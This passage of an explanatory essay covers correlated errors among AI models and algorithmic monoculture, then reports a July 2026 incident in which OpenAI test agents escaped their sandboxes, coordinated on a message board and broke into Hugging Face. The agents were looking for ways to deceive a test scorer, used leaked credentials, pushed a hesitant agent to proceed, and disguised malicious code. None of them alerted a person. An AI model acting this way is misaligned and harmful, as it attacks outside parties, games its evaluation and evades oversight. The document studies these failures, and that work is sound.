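This correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half the outcomes are yes, and two forecasters pick random numbers around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast 0.04, so the correlation between their errors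 is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

Two people guessing at random would thus score higher than the three models. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared bias.

### How much agreement is too much?

The leaderboard results also depend on how often one expects independent models to be wrong together. Suppose half the questions in an exam are easy and two models always get them right. On the hard half, each model is wrong 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each is then wrong on 20% of all questions, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 4%. They are actually both wrong on 8%, because all their errors fall in the hard half.

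Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. If a question has three wrong options, and a model that errs picks the most tempting one 75% of the time and each of the others equally often, two independent models that both err will pick the same wrong option about 59% of the time. Kim and colleagues measured almost exactly that rate on HELM.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with such effects included. (Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used a formula from educational testing:

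P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, and aᵢ measures how strongly the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ converts the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as its own item, so the formula can also represent a tempting wrong answer. Accounting for difficulty removed most of the excess correlation on HELM and made some of it slightly negative. On the other leaderboard, some correlation remained, and the models formed clusters that seemed to follow developer and model family.

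Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any amount of agreement. If a baseline sorts the questions into types by exactly which models get them wrong, every model's result is fixed within each type, so no correlation is left to explain. Researchers using such a baseline would never detect a shared weakness. The data alone cannot determine how flexible the baseline should be, so researchers have to decide which kinds of agreement they regard as normal and justify that choice.

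The measured correlation also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation shrank to the level of noise, because the questions that all of them missed just looked difficult. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. The low correlation on HELM could therefore mean that its models err independently, or that they are all so similar that the analysis has no dissimilar models to compare them with.

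The coding experiment is easier to interpret. The same 18 programs failed on each of the 419 inputs. Difficulty could explain why many programs failed on these inputs, but if each program failed on a hard input by chance, the set of failing programs would change from one input to the next. The explanation makes no difference to someone who relies on a majority vote, since the vote fails just as badly when a question is hard for every model as when the models share a flaw.

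### When everyone uses the better algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind, is a form of the homogenization that Bommasani and colleagues described. Kleinberg and Raghavan argued in 2021 that it can do harm even if the shared algorithm is better than the ones it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, in which two firms hire one person each, in random order.

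Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is excellent. Each firm has a private algorithm that ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. A shared algorithm does slightly better, with 64%, 24% and 12%. If both firms use the shared ranking, they hire its top two candidates, so they get the excellent one 88% of the time.

With private algorithms, the firm that goes first finds the excellent candidate 60% of the time. If it doesn't, the other firm makes a fresh assessment and prefers the excellent candidate to the other remaining one with a probability of 72.5%. The total is

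0.60 + 0.40 × 0.725 = 0.89

The firms do better together when each uses its own, less accurate algorithm, because the second algorithm can correct the first one's mistakes. But each firm gains by switching to the more accurate shared algorithm. With private algorithms, each hires the excellent candidate 44.5% of the time. If one firm switches alone, its rate rises to 47.2% and the other's falls to about 43%. The other firm then gains by switching too, and both end up at 44%.

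The loss in this example is small, and Hedden and Raghavan say the loss in the original result is small too. They also doubt its assumption that private algorithms make independent errors, because such algorithms often learn from overlapping data. They cite later work which found that if firms can choose freely among algorithms, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach.

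### Does a shared algorithm exclude more people?

A more common objection is that it's unfair for every employer to use the same algorithm, because someone it scores too low could be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 language models that scored 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms use the same model for the same job description, they interview the same quarter, and 75% get none. Some of these applicants may be unsuitable, so their exclusion isn't necessarily unfair.

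Hedden and Raghavan reply that jobs matter more than interviews, and that the number of jobs stays the same. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people remain unemployed whichever algorithms the firms use. A shared ranking leaves out the bottom ten, while separate rankings can leave out someone whom every firm ranks second, because each firm prefers somebody else. A single biased algorithm could exclude a whole social group, but Hedden and Raghavan show that separate algorithms can also do this, even if none of them ranks the group last. They add that bias is easier to find in one algorithm than in the interaction of many.

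When Kim and colleagues gave each firm exactly one job to fill, the results partly supported this reply. If all the firms used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because they received several offers and could choose. But the best applicants were less likely to find work in that simulation than in any other with language models. Firms did best with the latest model from each company. Those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

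Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a different objection, that a shared algorithm may stop exploring. If it underrates an option after a few bad results, nobody tries that option again and the error is never corrected. With separate algorithms, each has its own chance to discover the option's value. Hedden and Raghavan prove that if everyone always picks what currently looks best, a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to miss the better of two options over a long enough period. In their hiring simulations, however, a single algorithm that pooled the separate algorithms' initial information made better choices than the separate algorithms did. Building it may be impractical, because someone would have to collect what every firm knows.

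The reply about fairness works because jobs are limited, so when one person is rejected, another gets the offer. Software failures don't balance out this way. When 18 programs make the wrong launch decision, this doesn't cause another program to make the right one.

### Making mistakes less alike

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether several models trained on the same data can be made to fail together less often. If three models are each trained on their own data and each misjudges a certain person 10% of the time, all three will misjudge that person 0.1% of the time. When the models share data, how often they fail together depends on where the errors come from. Some errors come from random choices during training, such as the initial weights, and training again with different choices can make those errors coincide less often.

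Other errors come from gaps in the data, which retraining cannot fill. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment, and the training set has 3,000 examples. The probability that it contains nobody from that group is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and in that case all the models may fail on the group's members. Doubling the data reduces the probability to 0.25%. Cohen and colleagues prove their results for simple classifiers, not for language models, but agents with the same pretrained weights also share any gaps in the pretraining data.

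Developers who use one agent to write code and another to review it can measure how far the two share weaknesses. For a given task, let b be the probability that the first agent writes a flaw and t the probability that the reviewer misses it. Ghanem uses a formula based on work by Eckhardt and Lee from 1985:

P(flaw gets through) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the tasks that are hard for the writer are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose half the tasks are hard. The writer produces flaws in 18% of the hard tasks and 2% of the easy ones, and the reviewer misses 35% of the flaws in hard tasks and 5% of those in easy ones. On average, the writer's rate is 10% and the reviewer's is 20%, so if their failures were independent, flaws would get through in 2% of tasks. The actual rate is 3.2%.

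To estimate this effect, Ghanem proposes comparing how often the reviewer misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted independently. Here the rates are 32% and 20%, a ratio of 1.6, where 1 would indicate independence. Switching to a model from another company may lower the ratio, but Ghanem expects more from other kinds of checks, such as program analysers and mathematical proofs, for the faults they cover. An ordinary test with the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) would expose the circle mistake no matter how many programs agreed on the wrong answer. No such check can determine which reading of the angle condition the customer intended, so Ghanem leaves decisions about the specification to people.

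## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: hundreds of agents acting together

Unlike the coding agents that repeated the circle mistake, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents made contact with one another in July 2026, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers were copies of one model.

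OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no intended connection to other agents or the open internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its commercial products to measure the models' full ability.

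The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, and it excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. The transcripts were so long that the researchers used other AI agents to do most of the reading, and they caught several errors in those agents' work.

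### From a request for help to an attack

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas on an internal service that other agents could reach. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, the service held more than 70,000 messages and files.

Agents exploited security flaws and leaked login details to escape their isolation and get into Hugging Face's systems. The attack escalated on 11 July. Early the next morning, many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the rest. OpenAI's security team began investigating on 19 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company discovered it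 was responsible when it asked for stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol and not intended for release. How closely the two models' weights are related has not been made public. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

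### Why the agents wanted access

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But the published ExploitGym paper describes a check on how an agent obtained its flag, and the agents concluded that a calculated flag would fail this check. They began looking for ways to deceive the scoring software and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

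Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not check these labels in detail, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions.

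The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained their flags, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

In the transcripts, many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. This contradicts Fortune (2026), which drew on Hugging Face's own account and reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One of the writers of Hugging Face's account described the intruder as fairly cautious and not trying to break things. That is compatible with the transcripts, since an agent can avoid damage and still know that it has no permission.

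### Weights, tasks and messages

Hundreds of agents could have acted together because every copy had the same dispositions, because they faced the same task and incentives, or because they communicated. The evidence supports a role for all three but does not show how much each contributed.

Every copy of a model shares the dispositions that training produced. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It suspects that the habit came from legitimate training in teamwork. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, while the research model was in training. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the internal service, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had set up new message boards. They could not have copied the idea from the erased messages,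 so it must have come from their weights, their circumstances or both.

The agents' mailboxes are a small example of both independent invention and copying. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Similar weights and similar problems are enough to explain the second invention. Later, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox and copied the design, which required communication.

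The tasks mattered too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Even if every unsolved task came up, the total discussed was at most

198 / 0.93 ≈ 213

so no more than about 15 of the 700 other tasks came up. Copies of the same model evidently behaved very differently depending on the task. Agents also found the board more often when they had used a great deal of reasoning, and a hard task gives an agent more reason to keep going. This makes the effect of difficulty hard to separate from the effect of time spent.

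The timing is the best evidence for communication among the agents. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another reproduced it and posted the method. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The information available to the agents had changed that morning, while their weights and assigned tasks had stayed the same.

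Agents also used messages to assign each other work. One agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. The reward for an individual task cannot explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Many of these agents had little to lose, however, because they were almost out of time or had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them.

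The effects of dispositions and messages are hard to separate, because a message has an effect only if its recipient is inclined to act on it. OpenAI says its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on, a weakness closely related to prompt injection. In one case, an agent noted that it should not harm outside systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

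A search for agents that had used the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of 700 attackers ran on the research model and 5% on Sol, about 62% of the research model's agents on the board joined the attack, compared with 29% of Sol's. These percentages are estimates from rounded figures, and the two groups may have had different tasks, time limits or starting times. But agents on both models took part, so the attack did not require all participants to have the same weights.

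A proper test would give the same tasks to copies of one model and to a mixture of unrelated models, each with and without a message board. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they had no access to the research model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The published reports do not contain enough evidence to establish this. OpenAI's charts show unauthorised communication rising during training, but not what would have happened under different training.

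### The agents that stayed out

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. At most 53 did not, and the investigation does not give a reason for each. It describes one clear refusal, by an agent that called the activity malicious in its reasoning and concluded that it should stay away.

Other agents took part in the break-in but refused particular actions. One asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use.

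Identical weights therefore do not guarantee identical decisions. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, and each agent had different messages and results in its context window. But the differences between copies gave Hugging Face little protection, because one agent's discovery could reach all the others, while a refusal usually affected only the agent that made it. Suppose each of the 533 agents would refuse to look for a way in 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that all of them refuse is

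0.99⁵³³ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would be different, but even a rare willingness to attack matters when hundreds of agents can share the result.

An agent could have had a wider effect by alerting a person. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered this, and none did it. Some saw no way to reach anyone, and others treated the message board as the authority to report to.

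### Agreement in controlled experiments

Experiments with simpler tasks can isolate some of these causes. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) cites a finding by Ashery and colleagues (2025) that groups of interacting language models settle on shared conventions without a central coordinator. The spread of mailboxes on the agents' board is consistent with this finding.

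Ezaki and colleagues also cite Ballestero and colleagues (2026), who had language models play coordination games. When the payoffs rewarded players for choosing differently from one another, people began to do so, but the models' choices remained as similar as before. This could be a serious problem for agents that need to divide up work. On the ExploitGym board, agents reduced this problem by assigning one another separate jobs, though they still sometimes duplicated or overwrote each other's work.

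Ezaki and colleagues simulated a market in which 50 agents each chose one of 20 freight carriers. An even spread would give each carrier 2.5 requests. On the first day, agents running on OpenAI's GPT sent 34 to 38 of the 50 requests to the same carrier, although they could not see one another's choices.

Agents may also choose the same carrier for reasons other than a shared model. Agents running on Claude and Gemini also chose that carrier more often than any other, and different models can reasonably prefer a carrier that is cheap and reliable. In this market, dividing the agents among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect on concentration, while showing agents each carrier's remaining capacity reduced it by a third. This supports the view that similar circumstances can lead agents to act alike even without messages or shared weights, but choosing a carrier is much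 simpler than a campaign lasting several days.

### Stopping every copy at once

When many agents depend on one set of weights, a developer that controls the computers running them can stop them all with one decision. After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. If the weights had been openly available, copies could have kept running elsewhere.

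This control helps only if someone decides to use it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, OpenAI paused evaluations and fixed the security flaws it knew about, but then restarted the evaluations with the same research model. The agents found other flaws within days.

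Quarantining the model protected OpenAI from further harm by it, but also prevented the experiments that would best explain its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model or repeat the incident under different conditions, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either. Keeping a copy in a securely isolated laboratory would allow such experiments, provided the isolation did not fail again.

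No customers lost a service, because OpenAI had never released the research model. But GPT-5.6 Sol was still publicly available when the reports came out in August, with safeguards that the test versions had lacked. Withdrawing Sol would have stopped every agent that depended on it, whether it worked for an airline or a clinic. Switching to another model takes preparation, because harnesses and LoRA additions are often fitted to the old one.

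The investigators also depended on Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly Sol, to analyse the transcripts, which they could not have read by hand in six days. Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. Checking a sample of the transcripts with an unrelated model would have reduced their dependence on one of the two models they were investigating.
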